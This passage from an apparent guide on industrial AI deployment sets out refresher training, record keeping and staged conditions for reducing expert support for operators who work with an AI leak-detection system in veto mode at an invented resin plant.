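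The table gives a starting programme for veto mode. As with the initial training, the hours are estimates for an invented plant.

| Practice | How often | Hours a year per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leak judgements without the AI, on shift or from recordings | Every quarter | 2 |
| Switching the AI to advice mode or off | Every quarter | 2 |
| Cases in which the AI is silently wrong, with new errors each time | Every six months | 4 |
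| Closing valves by hand, including an isolation that stops halfway | Every six months | 2 |
| Team exercise with a late or absent specialist | Every year | 2 |
| Restart after an unexplained isolation, with both specialists | Every year | 2 |
| Full test on new cases | Every year | 2 |

This comes to 16 hours a year per operator, or 320 hours for all 20. The plant should shorten the intervals if scores fall between refreshers, and can lengthen them if scores hold steady for two years.

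Real cases alone would not provide the ten judgements, so recordings have to make up the difference. The plant's AI flags 60 suspected leaks a quarter, an average of three per operator, and about eight of the 20 operators would get fewer than three by chance. In automatic mode, nearly all ten judgements would have to come from recordings, and most of the recordings should be hard cases like those the AI refers.

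An operator who misses the quarterly minimum should work beside a qualified colleague until they have caught up. The catch-up session should follow the pilots' rule and include a failure, such as two recordings on which the AI gave a confident but wrong verdict.

The records should allow someone outside the plant to check that the practice took place and whether it worked. The plant should record:

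- each judgement without the AI, with the date, the operator, the answer and the version of the AI in use;
- each test result, and any retraining that followed;
- each change to the model, the sensors or the operating domain, with the reason for repeating the assessment or not;
- each call to a specialist, with the waiting time and the answer.

The software can log most of this automatically. US nuclear plants must keep each operator's examination papers and answers until that operator's licence comes up for renewal, every six years. The resin plant should keep its records for as long as the AI is in service, because it needs the old scores to recognise a slow decline.

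### When the plant can reduce expert support

Expert support is expensive, so managers will want to cut it once operators call the experts less often. Operators may call less because they have learned to answer the questions themselves, but they may also have stopped noticing problems. To find out which, the plant can stage a few situations that require a call, such as a camera partly hidden by scaffolding, and count how many operators recognise them.

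Suppose the plant has an AI specialist on shift for the first four weeks of veto mode, and no urgent question arises. This is weak evidence that the specialist is unnecessary, because even if urgent questions arose three times every four weeks on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of four weeks without one. The plant can reasonably move the specialist from the shift to the shared desk, where help is still available within minutes, but it should not end specialist support altogether.

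Cutting the desk's staff in proportion to the number of calls would make long waits more common. If calls from the 12 sites fell by half, one specialist could easily handle the work, but about 9 percent of callers would wait more than half an hour, compared with 1.4 percent with two specialists at the original call rate. The number of these long waits would rise from about 60 to about 195 a year.

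The plant should reduce support by one step at a time, and only if:

- operators have passed the latest tests, including the staged situations that require a call;
- specialists have turned the common questions into procedures that operators can follow;
- the model, the sensors and the operating domain have not changed for six months;
- the plant can hold a safe state for longer than the new waiting time;
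- the contract allows the plant to restore the old level of support within days.

The last condition matters most after an update or a change of supplier, when operators may have questions that no procedure covers. Some work should continue even if there are few calls. The AI specialist still has to compare each new version of the model with the old one, and the functional safety specialist still has to approve restarts after unexplained isolations, because an operator's growing experience with one version of the AI cannot replace either check.
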